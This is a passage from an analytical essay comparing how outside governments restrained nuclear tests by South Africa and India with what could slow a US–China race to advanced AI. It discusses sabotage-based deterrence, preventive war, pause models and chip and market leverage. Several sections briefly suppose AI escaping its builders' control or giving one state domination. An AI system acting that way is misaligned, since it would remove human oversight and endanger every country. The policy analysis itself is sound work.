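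Carnegie and Carson propose that states give their intelligence on nuclear proliferation to an international body that can act on it and keep it secret. They compiled data on intelligence disclosures and looked at all known cases of proliferation. They found that as the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting secrets, governments shared more intelligence with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But the agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, which makes it harder to attribute these changes to secrecy alone. The arrangement also gives the states that supply the intelligence some quiet influence over the agency.

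Publicising a violation can do damage even when no source is at risk. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that it shows everyone how common cheating is and makes the violator's neighbours feel less safe, so other states may start to cheat too. In slides for an earlier version, *Spotlight* (2014), they reduced this to the rule that an enforcer should publicise a violation unless it expects both that the violator will carry on regardless and that other states will respond with violations of their own.

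### A Soviet tip about the Kalahari

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. He asked for "energetic efforts" to stop the country from becoming a nuclear power, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Britain, France and West Germany received similar messages. The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the letter to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, identified the site in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep.

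South Africa was the builder in this case. The Soviet Union resembled a rival in some ways, because it had allegedly considered attacking South Africa's uranium enrichment plant. American officials reportedly rejected that option, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. By August 1977 the Soviet Union was asking other governments to put pressure on South Africa.

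The Soviet Union soon moved from private letters to a public accusation, which its news agency TASS published on 8 August 1977. The same day, Warren Christopher, who was running the State Department while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was away, told Carter in *South African Nuclear Development* (1977) that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else.

American intelligence soon changed its view. On 13 August Farley (1977) wrote in a State Department memorandum, *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility. The next day the U.S. State Department (1977) wrote to the French foreign minister that American technical intelligence had confirmed a facility with many of the essential features of a test site. According to the newspaper article *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, Carter told Brezhnev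 privately on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report.

Philip Farley wanted to put the real pressure on South Africa in private. He proposed that France join the request for an inspection, because France was the main supplier of equipment for South Africa's nuclear power programme. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. South Africa would have only a few days to answer, partly because more time might let it disguise the site. Washington also asked the Soviet Union to take no immediate action for a week.

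Farley saw value in letting South Africa retreat quietly. He thought it could be acceptable for South Africa to refuse an inspection and dismantle the facility without admitting its purpose, if it also promised not to test, opened its plants to international inspection and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Pretoria gives its word

The American ambassador, William Bowdler, gave the South African foreign minister, Pik Botha, Carter's warning that a nuclear explosion would have "most serious consequences" for relations between the two countries. *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (Vance, 1977), which Botha received on 19 August, set out the evidence that had made the Americans suspicious.

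Washington lowered its demand the same day. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977) told American diplomats not to press South Africa so hard on inspection that it refused to compromise. For the time being, the United States would accept three assurances, which it might have to make public: that South Africa neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari facility was not for testing them, and that South Africa would never test one on its territory.

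The first assurance had to cover explosives for "any purpose, peaceful or otherwise". India had called its 1974 nuclear test peaceful, and American officials had noticed that South Africa's earlier replies sounded similar.

The United States could also threaten publicity. An international conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on Monday 22 August. On 20 August, Christopher sent Vance and the White House a statement for Andrew Young, the American ambassador to the United Nations, to read there. The U.S. State Department's *Contingency Statement on South African Nuclear Program for Lagos Conference* (1977) would have announced that without adequate assurances the United States would suspend nuclear cooperation and seek an urgent meeting of the Security Council. Christopher proposed showing the text to the South Africans and giving them until Monday.

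The draft deliberately left out what American intelligence knew, though it included an optional sentence about signs of test preparations in the Kalahari. The Americans had therefore told Botha privately about evidence they were reluctant to reveal publicly, much as Carnegie and Carson would expect.

Christopher's telegram ends with news that arrived after his staff had drafted the statement. Brand Fourie, South Africa's top foreign ministry official, had telephoned Bowdler to say, rather cryptically, that there was "no problem" with the three assurances. So South Africa gave way before Washington had approved the ultimatum about Lagos. But South Africa also knew that the conference was coming and that TASS had already accused it in public, so the private warning was not the only pressure on it.

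On 23 August 1977, Carter announced South Africa's three assurances and said that the United States would keep monitoring the situation (Carter 1977, *The President's News Conference*). He had obtained the assurances largely in private, and he made them public so that breaking them would embarrass South Africa.

The announcement still caused trouble in South Africa. New Zealand's The Press (1977) reported Prime Minister John Vorster's complaint that the world had ignored South Africa's peaceful enrichment process and now suddenly accused it of wanting to explode a bomb. A few days later the finance minister, Owen Horwood, said that if South Africa wanted to do other things with its nuclear potential it would "jolly well do so". Botha intervened and Horwood issued a formal explanation, which The Press (1977) took as a sign of official embarrassment. Kurizaki's model includes this kind of domestic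 audience on the target's side.

South Africa's leaders could face that audience because they never admitted to retreating. Their second assurance, that the Kalahari site was not for nuclear tests, was false, but it let them cancel a test while denying that they had planned one. The Americans kept their evidence out of public statements, which protected their intelligence and made the denial easier to maintain.

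### What South Africa gave up

South Africa did not test, and it later credited outside pressure. In March 1993, after President F. W. de Klerk admitted that the country had once had nuclear weapons, the state arms company Armscor said it had been preparing an underground test in 1977. The head of state stopped the work when he learned that "international opinion turned against him", according to the statement quoted by Carlin (1993) in *Pretoria came close to dropping nuclear bomb on Luanda*. The statement was made sixteen years later, so it is weaker evidence than a record of Vorster's discussions would be, but it fits the order of events.

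South Africa gave up less than it appeared to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that the country had not yet produced enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. It had planned a "cold" test for August 1977, using a depleted uranium core that could not produce a nuclear explosion, and a real nuclear test for 1978. It lost little at the time by giving up the cold test, but it also lost the use of the site for the 1978 test.

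American intelligence agencies were half right about South Africa's nuclear plans. On 22 August, after Fourie's call, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, sent Carter their assessment in *Information Items* (Brzezinski 1977). They believed no foreseeable Western threat would deter South Africa from testing once it had decided to. They also thought nothing foreseeable would end the weapons programme, though Vorster might delay a test if he hoped for a major change in American policy. Brzezinski noted that the agencies had assumed South Africa could test within weeks, but it could not have tested a real bomb that soon.

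The programme continued. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* records that South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and was working on a seventh when it stopped. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that de Klerk ordered a halt shortly after becoming president in 1989, twelve years after the Kalahari affair. By then, it says, the end of the Cold War had reduced tensions in the region and many in the government had come to think the weapons unnecessary.

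The promise also left Washington with little to observe. About eight months after the discovery of the site, the American intelligence memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* stated that its writers were "far from certain" what South Africa was doing. In 1987, during heavy fighting in Angola, South Africa reopened one of the shafts, this time with a hangar over it. Carlin presumed the hangar was meant to hide the work from satellites.

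### India holds back in 1995

The American approach to India in December 1995 was similar. Ambassador Wisner went to Prime Minister Rao's office with a satellite picture that showed activity at the Pokhran test site in the Rajasthan desert. He could also point to American law, which required sanctions on a country such as India if it tested, regardless of the president's wishes. The sanctions included an end to most aid and military sales and American opposition to World Bank loans.

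After the *New York Times* published the story, the Indian government denied that it was preparing a test. Like the South Africans, Rao could then do nothing and claim that nothing had changed. But publicity did not necessarily help, because an opposition that favoured the bomb could now accuse him of giving in to Washington.

Rao never gave a full public account of his reasons. After Rao died in December 2004, his successor, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, said Rao had told him in 1996 that the bomb was ready. If Vajpayee remembered this correctly, Rao had kept the means to test and left the decision to the next government. Whether or not the warning changed Rao's mind, India kept its test site and its weapons programme.

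### India hides its preparations in 1998

Vajpayee became prime minister in March 1998 in a coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party, whose manifesto had promised to exercise the nuclear option. He told only a few people that he had approved tests. Indian officials let visiting Americans believe that the new government would first carry out a long review of defence policy. Washington urged restraint in general terms, but it had no evidence of a coming test to confront India with.

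Army engineers at Pokhran did much of the work at night and returned their machines to the same places before morning, so that satellite pictures taken on different days would look alike. Scientists visited in army uniform. India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May.

American satellites photographed signs of the final preparations a few hours before the first explosions, according to press reports at the time, but no analyst studied the pictures until it was too late. In 1977 American analysts knew where to look because the Soviet Union had told them.

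Vajpayee explained his reasons in a letter to President Clinton that the *New York Times* published. He cited a nuclear-armed neighbour, meaning China, that had attacked India in 1962 and had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan carried out its own tests at the end of May. The United States imposed the sanctions its law required and had lifted most of them by the autumn of 2001.

Wisner's briefing probably helped India learn what American satellites could see, as American officials later complained. But India had also learned from the *New York Times* that the Americans were watching Pokhran, and it had surprised Washington with its first test in 1974, long before the briefing. The new government was also keener to test than Rao had been, so even a timely warning might have failed.

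| | South Africa, 1977 | India, 1995 | India, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Washington found out | A Soviet tip, then its own satellites | Its own satellites | India's announcement after the test |
| Private pressure | Warnings from Carter and Vance | A satellite picture shown to Rao's office | General appeals for restraint |
| Publicity beforehand | TASS | *New York Times* | None about the preparations |
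| Penalty in prospect | Damaged relations, with an end to nuclear cooperation in reserve | Sanctions required by law | Sanctions required by law |
| Test | None | None | Five devices in three days |
| Weapons programme | Continued until de Klerk's halt order | Continued | Continued |

### Choosing between a private and a public warning

In both successful cases, American officials showed or described their evidence in private while the accusation was already in the press. The target could deny the accusation and quietly stop work. This fits Kurizaki's argument, though a public accusation need not humiliate a government that can plausibly deny it. If the outsider publishes its photographs, the government can no longer do so.

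The best argument for publicity in these episodes is that it set a deadline. South Africa had to satisfy Washington before the Lagos conference or face calls for much harsher measures. Publicity is also more useful when the outsider has little of its own to withhold and needs action from governments the target depends on. France mattered in 1977 because it sold South Africa more nuclear equipment than the United States did.

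But the same penalties India faced in 1995 did not prevent its nuclear tests in 1998. Other governments had not detected the preparations, so they could not ask Vajpayee to cancel them, and after the tests sanctions could only punish him. An outsider who has not detected a secret act can try to deter it only with general threats, which a determined government will already have taken into account.

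Showing a target the evidence can therefore restrain it now, but may leave the outsider with less warning of later attempts. This is more worthwhile if a delay is likely to change the target's mind or if the outsider has other sources that it keeps secret, and less so if the target will simply try again in secret. Going through an international agency may ease the problem, but an agency has limited access to a state that has not accepted its inspections, and neither South Africa in 1977 nor India had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

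Outsiders also found it much easier to stop a test than a weapons programme. A test happens on a particular day at a site that outsiders can photograph, and a government can postpone it without giving up its laboratories or its uranium. In 1977 the Americans had an inspection team ready to fly to South Africa but instead accepted Pretoria's promise not to test. Insisting on inspection might have revealed more about the programme, but it might also have led Pretoria to refuse everything, including that promise.

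## Whether an AI race resembles the build-ups that outsiders have restrained

American officials could ask South Africa and India to call off a nuclear test because both sides knew what a test was, and a satellite could show where it would happen. An outsider that wants to slow an AI race first has to decide what to ask for. One of the rivals in that race may also have a stronger reason to attack than in any earlier case, because some analysts expect the first state with much more capable AI to gain a lasting military lead.

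### Why a lead in AI might be decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two degrees of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries but leave nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, for instance if AI helped one state find its opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers. They regard superintelligence less as a weapon than as a way to speed up all later military invention.

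The speed would come from AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, with 10,000 copies running. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a state that started a few months behind could soon be years behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several similar claims, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

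Others doubt it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that AI may improve more continuously, so that no single step gives a decisive advantage over a competitor only slightly behind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.) *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

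Nobody can settle the question yet, but a rival acts on what it believes, and the belief that AGI could produce a decisive weapon has reached officials. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025).

### What the rival would risk

In the running example, a strike is worth 7 to the rival and waiting is worth 3.7, mostly because the rival could still win a share of 0.4 in a later war. A decisive advantage for the builder reduces that share to zero. Fighting later would then bring 0 − 1 = −1, so the rival would not fight and the builder need concede nothing. Waiting is worth only this year's concession:

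1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

The threat needed to stop a strike is therefore 7 − 1 = 6, instead of 3.3.

How long the threat lasts and who makes the offers now matter less. A permanent threat need not be larger than a one-year threat, because the rival will have no bargaining power later for it to weaken. If the rival makes the offers, as in Powell's version, it keeps at most the 1 that a war would cost the builder. Waiting is then worth 1.9, and the threat needed is 5.1.

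A real rival would be less sure of what is coming. Let *d* be the chance it gives to the builder gaining a decisive advantage, and suppose that otherwise its share stays at 0.8, which is worth 7 after the cost of fighting. Waiting is worth

1 + 0.9 × 7 × (1 − *d*) = 7.3 − 6.3*d*

and a strike looks better once *d* exceeds about 5 per cent. This figure is so low because the example lets the rival attack at a cost of only 1. The United States and China, the likeliest contestants, both have nuclear weapons. Suppose a strike has a chance *e* of leading to nuclear war, and that such a war is worth −20 to the rival. A strike is now worth 7 − 27*e*. If *e* is 10 per cent, the rival attacks only if it puts *d* above 48 per cent. If it is certain that it will otherwise lose everything, it accepts a risk of nuclear war of up to 22 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the ordinary build-up.

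The builder's own arsenal thus provides much of the deterrence that an outsider's threat provided in the earlier cases, though it deters less as the rival grows more certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which this restraint fails. In a nuclear standoff, if π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy and *D* is the damage from retaliation, attacking is justified only if the prize is worth at least (1 − π)*D* ÷ π, leaving aside a fixed cost. If *D* is 100 and π is 10 per cent, the prize must be worth at least 900. The paper argues that an AGI race has no such safeguard, because the loser could not strike back. But this is true only after one side has won, and a preventive attack has to come earlier, while both sides still have their missiles.

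### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals could restrain one another without an outsider. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, each state expects its rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and so does not attempt one. Rivals would have reason to act because the project could threaten them whether it succeeded or its builders lost control of it. Their possible responses range from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

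The reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles Monteiro and Debs's argument about build-ups that a rival can see. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states punish a rival for a build-up rather than for an attack. This amounts to a small preventive attack, and it stays small only if the rival doesn't retaliate for the loss of its project.

A rival also has to find the right project in time. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most companies is easy and that satellites would readily spot a huge government AI facility. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, arguing that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A rival could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Rendall and colleagues also think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough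 to stop a programme.

Deterrence also requires the builder to know which step would bring an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to publicise their escalation ladders and use inspections to separate "destabilizing" projects from ordinary AI services, but a project that improves gradually may never cross an obvious line. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on a foreign AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

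Escalation is harder to control than the ladder suggests. If the victim takes covert sabotage for an ordinary fault, it learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. An open attack makes those limits clearer but also makes retaliation more likely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. A RAND strategy called "AGI Rideout" also relies on resilience, so that a state could withstand an adversary's AI without having to win or slow the race. In the example, a threat of only 3.3 would again be enough to hold back a rival that could keep a share of 0.4 despite the builder's AI.

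MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might try than as a way to keep the peace. It works best against a single large project that is easy to spot, and neither side can be sure that the other will have one.

### How likely a preventive war is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most direct study of whether an AI race could lead to preventive war. Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that shape the risk of such a war and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They leave technical questions aside and consider what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

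Rendall and colleagues weigh many of the conditions that would matter:

- **Belief.** Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself would change that.
- **Feasibility.** An attack might not eliminate the programme.
- **Retaliation.** It is hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a state might do so again to avoid a decisive disadvantage.
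- **Other disputes.** Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could make a crisis there more dangerous.

The first of these is the hardest for an outsider to handle. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Explaining to leaders how large AI's effects could be may therefore make them more careful with their own projects but also more afraid of others'.

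A state that already has a monopoly could attack with less fear of retaliation, which is one reason to worry more about it. The nuclear precedent is mildly reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it attacked neither country. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the winner of the race would be the state that outsiders most need to restrain, but by then it would depend little on them.

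### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. A state has reason to race only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and governments are rational enough to see it. But then its rivals will see it too, and will treat the project as a threat to their survival. The state can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, which contradicts the case for racing; if it can keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required; or if its rivals expect to win the race themselves, in which case its own victory is far from certain.

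They add that an AI able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the state that built it if its builders lost control. Even under control, it would give whoever ran it enough power at home to endanger a democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the others do and races only because it expects the others to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* combines the two dilemmas in one model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to the analysis could allow cooperation.

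The argument works against anyone who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against a government that expects a large but not decisive advantage, or one that thinks its rivals will be slow to notice. It is also not enough for two states to want the same agreement, as Argentina and Chile found in March 1902.

### When a pause would serve each state

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance (an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers) that people lose control of the AI and both states suffer a loss of *C*.

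Racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses, and does so by more when the technology is predictable. They measure uncertainty about the technology by σ. For two evenly matched states, pausing is the better reply to a pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) ÷ 0.30 − 1

With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, this comes to 0.777 ÷ 0.30 − 1 = 1.6, so loss of control has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, *C* has to reach 8.9. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too.

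The same approach gives the ranges of *C* for other cases.

| Case | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause if they trust each other | Both pause without needing trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level race, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | – | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty about the technology | Below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| The same as the first, with a winner's advantage of 0.7 | Below 0.8 | – | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
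| Winner takes all, but one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | – | Above 3.6 |

Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier to reach, for much the same reason that a guaranteed share reduced the rival's motive to attack. The last row shows that pressure on the leader alone can fail, because the leader has enough to lose that it would pause anyway, while the follower sees its only chance to catch up.

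The "moratorium" in the model is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as before and no risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also leave out war and cheating, and they assume that both states know *C*. They acknowledge that states act on their perception of that cost, which they believe is rising. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe.

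Perceptions of the prize matter just as much, and Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. But they find it far from clear that China is racing. China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were, at least in public, and the American government has loosened its own controls on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could start one.

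### Promising not to use the advantage

If the United States is going to lead in AI, it could try to reassure its rivals about how it would use that lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how it could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten another state's survival. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because the promise has to hold when the United States is far more powerful than it is today and when other people may be running it.

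Most of the usual signals fail this test. Spending money now to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive government would spend it too, to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. A public promise puts the country's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and a dominant state would have less need for a good reputation abroad. Patell and Guest see more promise in putting valuable assets in escrow, which the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. The assets would have to be worth more than what it could gain by domination.

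The strongest assurance would be AI that was unable to help dominate other countries or refused to do so. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would also have trouble checking such a safeguard, which would have to cover every later system that the AI helped to build.

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult if the rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power. But they think it becomes more feasible when the rival doubts that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to dominate. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, the chance of domination is one in eight. By the earlier formula, with *d* now standing for that chance, waiting is worth 7.3 − 6.3 × 0.125 = 6.5, and a threat of 0.5 is enough to prevent a strike, even without counting nuclear retaliation. If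 American assurances halve the last of the three chances, a threat of 0.1 is enough. A modest promise can therefore greatly reduce the threat needed while the future is uncertain, which is a reason to make it early.

### What an outsider could see and ask for

These arguments mostly concern the two leading powers. Whether anyone else could restrain them depends partly on how closely AI resembles past arms build-ups.

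| | Battleships, 1902 | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others can see | Orders at foreign yards, and the ships themselves | Shafts, tremors and fallout | Data centres, but not what they are computing |
| Threshold | Delivery of a ship | An explosion | None that governments agree on |
| Who builds | Governments, through private yards | Governments | Mostly companies, some with government contracts |
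| Civilian value | Very little | Very little | Large |
| Time to respond | Eighteen months from order to delivery | Sometimes only days after discovery | Unknown, and shorter if AI speeds up its own development |
| Who is in danger | Mainly the two states | Anyone exposed to fallout | Possibly everyone |

Outsiders can see data centres, much as American satellites detected the shafts in the Kalahari, but one that trains a dangerous system may look the same as one that runs a chatbot. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to verify both that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the economy. That might be true of a secret government programme, but it is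 a poor description of companies that sell general-purpose AI and keep improving it. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so monitoring hardware may work only for a limited time.

The lack of a clear threshold is a more serious difference, because it makes it hard to frame a demand as narrow as cancelling a nuclear test. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that nobody knows how to define AGI, so any builder told not to build it could claim to have complied. The closest equivalent to a nuclear test may be the start of fully autonomous AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as the path to a strategic monopoly. But that could happen gradually. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering,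 and that the early stages of a feedback loop in AI research are arguably visible now.

### Companies, customers and speed

AI companies decide for themselves what to build, whereas governments ordered the battleships of 1902 from private firms and could cancel the orders. An outsider that wins over a government may therefore still have to wait for it to restrain its own companies. There may also be many developers to restrain. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, although few states could pay for a frontier project.

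A company's AI project can alarm a rival government even if the company's own government has little control over it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest. The American government has since awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI.

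A country would lose far more by giving up AI than by giving up a battleship. South Korea could abandon the French reprocessing plant and keep its power reactors, but the same AI may help design both weapons and medicines. A country still needs a substitute for what it gives up, which here would have to be something like keeping today's systems and developing new ones more slowly. A country that expects superintelligence to transform its economy may not accept that.

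Speed is the least certain difference and could be the most important. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, report that the expected date has moved rapidly closer since then and that many now expect AGI within a decade. More than half of those surveyed also thought technological progress was at least as likely as not to become over ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level. Sceptics answer that new ideas would still have to go through procurement and production, which would delay their military use.

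If AI research ran ten times faster, the eighteen months' notice in the Pacts of May would cover fifteen years of progress at the old pace. A late jump in power would make early successes even more misleading than in the earlier example of an uneven shift. If the last step takes the rival's share to zero instead of 0.4, the required size of the first two threats stays the same, but the third rises from 1.8 to 4.5, which is eight times the second.

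### When the outsider is also at risk

In the earlier cases, an outsider could usually stay out of the quarrel. Britain stood to lose little beyond its loans and trade if Argentina and Chile went to war. If AI escaped human control, or gave one state power over all the others, countries with no part in the race would suffer too. In this respect an AI race is more like nuclear testing, whose fallout also reached uninvolved countries.

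A shared danger makes outsiders' warnings easier to believe, because they have something of their own to lose, as the Gulf states did in 2026. It also threatens the builder, which could then have a reason to stop even if it doesn't trust its rival. But nuclear fallout could be measured, while the loss of control over superintelligence is a prediction, and builders that reject the prediction will not have this reason to stop.

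Having a stake in the AI race also makes an outsider less neutral. Argentina and Chile let the British king hold their unfinished ships because he had no stake in which of them was stronger. A country that fears domination by whoever wins the AI race has reason to want both sides to stop, but it may also have reason to prefer one winner to the other. If that country offers to act as judge or inspector, the side it likes less will suspect it of favoring the other.

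## What other governments could withhold or offer to slow the AI race

The United States and China are rivals in the AI race, so an outside government that slows one of them improves the other's chances. This problem hardly arose when the United States pressed Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons program.

Neither country relies on a single protector or supplier as Taiwan did, but both need goods, customers and investors from abroad. Another government can gain leverage by threatening to withhold these only if the country building AI values them more than the AI and can't get them elsewhere, and if the government withholding them can withstand the harm to itself.

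### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced chips depend on several countries that are not leading the race. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors for them. Japanese firms produce most of the light-sensitive chemicals. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI processors, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory used with those processors.

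Cutting off new chipmaking machines would take years to have much effect because existing factories would keep producing, although losing spare parts and servicing would affect them sooner. Cutting off finished processors or memory would, within months, stop a company from expanding its data centres. Under either measure, the company could keep using the chips it already has.

Suppose a builder's stock of chips doubles every year, and better algorithms double what it can do with each chip. Its effective computing power then grows fourfold a year. Under a complete chip embargo, only the algorithms improve, so after two years the builder has 4 times its original power instead of 16 times. It still reaches 16 times after four years, so even a complete embargo only halves its speed in this example.

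At American urging, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. China responded by trying to make its own, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips.

Withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from the United States would be much harder. ASML's best machines use a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could stop the Dutch company from building them. Taiwan needs American arms, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops.

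Two recent disputes show that embargoes on components can disappoint or backfire. In July 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays. South Korean manufacturers drew on stocks, found other suppliers and kept their factories running, and the restrictions lasted until 2023. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to overrule the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers warned that they would soon run short, and in November the Dutch government suspended its intervention. Nexperia's chips are cheap and simple, but the carmakers could not replace them in a few weeks.

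### Access to the European market

The European Union can put pressure on AI companies directly. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

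Regulators can act quickly against a product already on sale. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. It brought ChatGPT back four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. OpenAI wanted its Italian users, and the changes were a small burden.

Slowing down would cost a company far more than testing would. Suppose a company earns 100 a year, of which 20 comes from the EU, and the maximum fine is 3. If testing costs 2, the company will test. If a rule costs more than 3, the company does better to pay the fine each year, unless the Commission can shut it out of the market. Exclusion would cost the company 20, which is not enough to make it give up a new model that it values at 30. If countries that account for another 15 of its income joined the EU in threatening exclusion, the company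 would stand to lose 35 and would give up the model.

LaForge and Orr have proposed that middle powers use conditional market access as leverage. The Future of Life Institute went further in September 2026, when its president urged every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements and to halt the most dangerous work, particularly AI that improves itself (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

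A shared rule also keeps companies from falling behind one another by complying, because every company that wants to sell in those markets has to obey it. But the AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the European market, and it does not cover military AI or most research before release. A company could therefore sell a tested model in Europe and use a more capable one at home to speed up its own research, the step that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most. To influence that research, other governments would have to make access to their markets depend on what a company does in its own laboratories.

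A European ban would also be less effective against China, because Chinese developers publish many of their models as files that anyone can download. They therefore have less European income to lose, and the ban would be harder to enforce.

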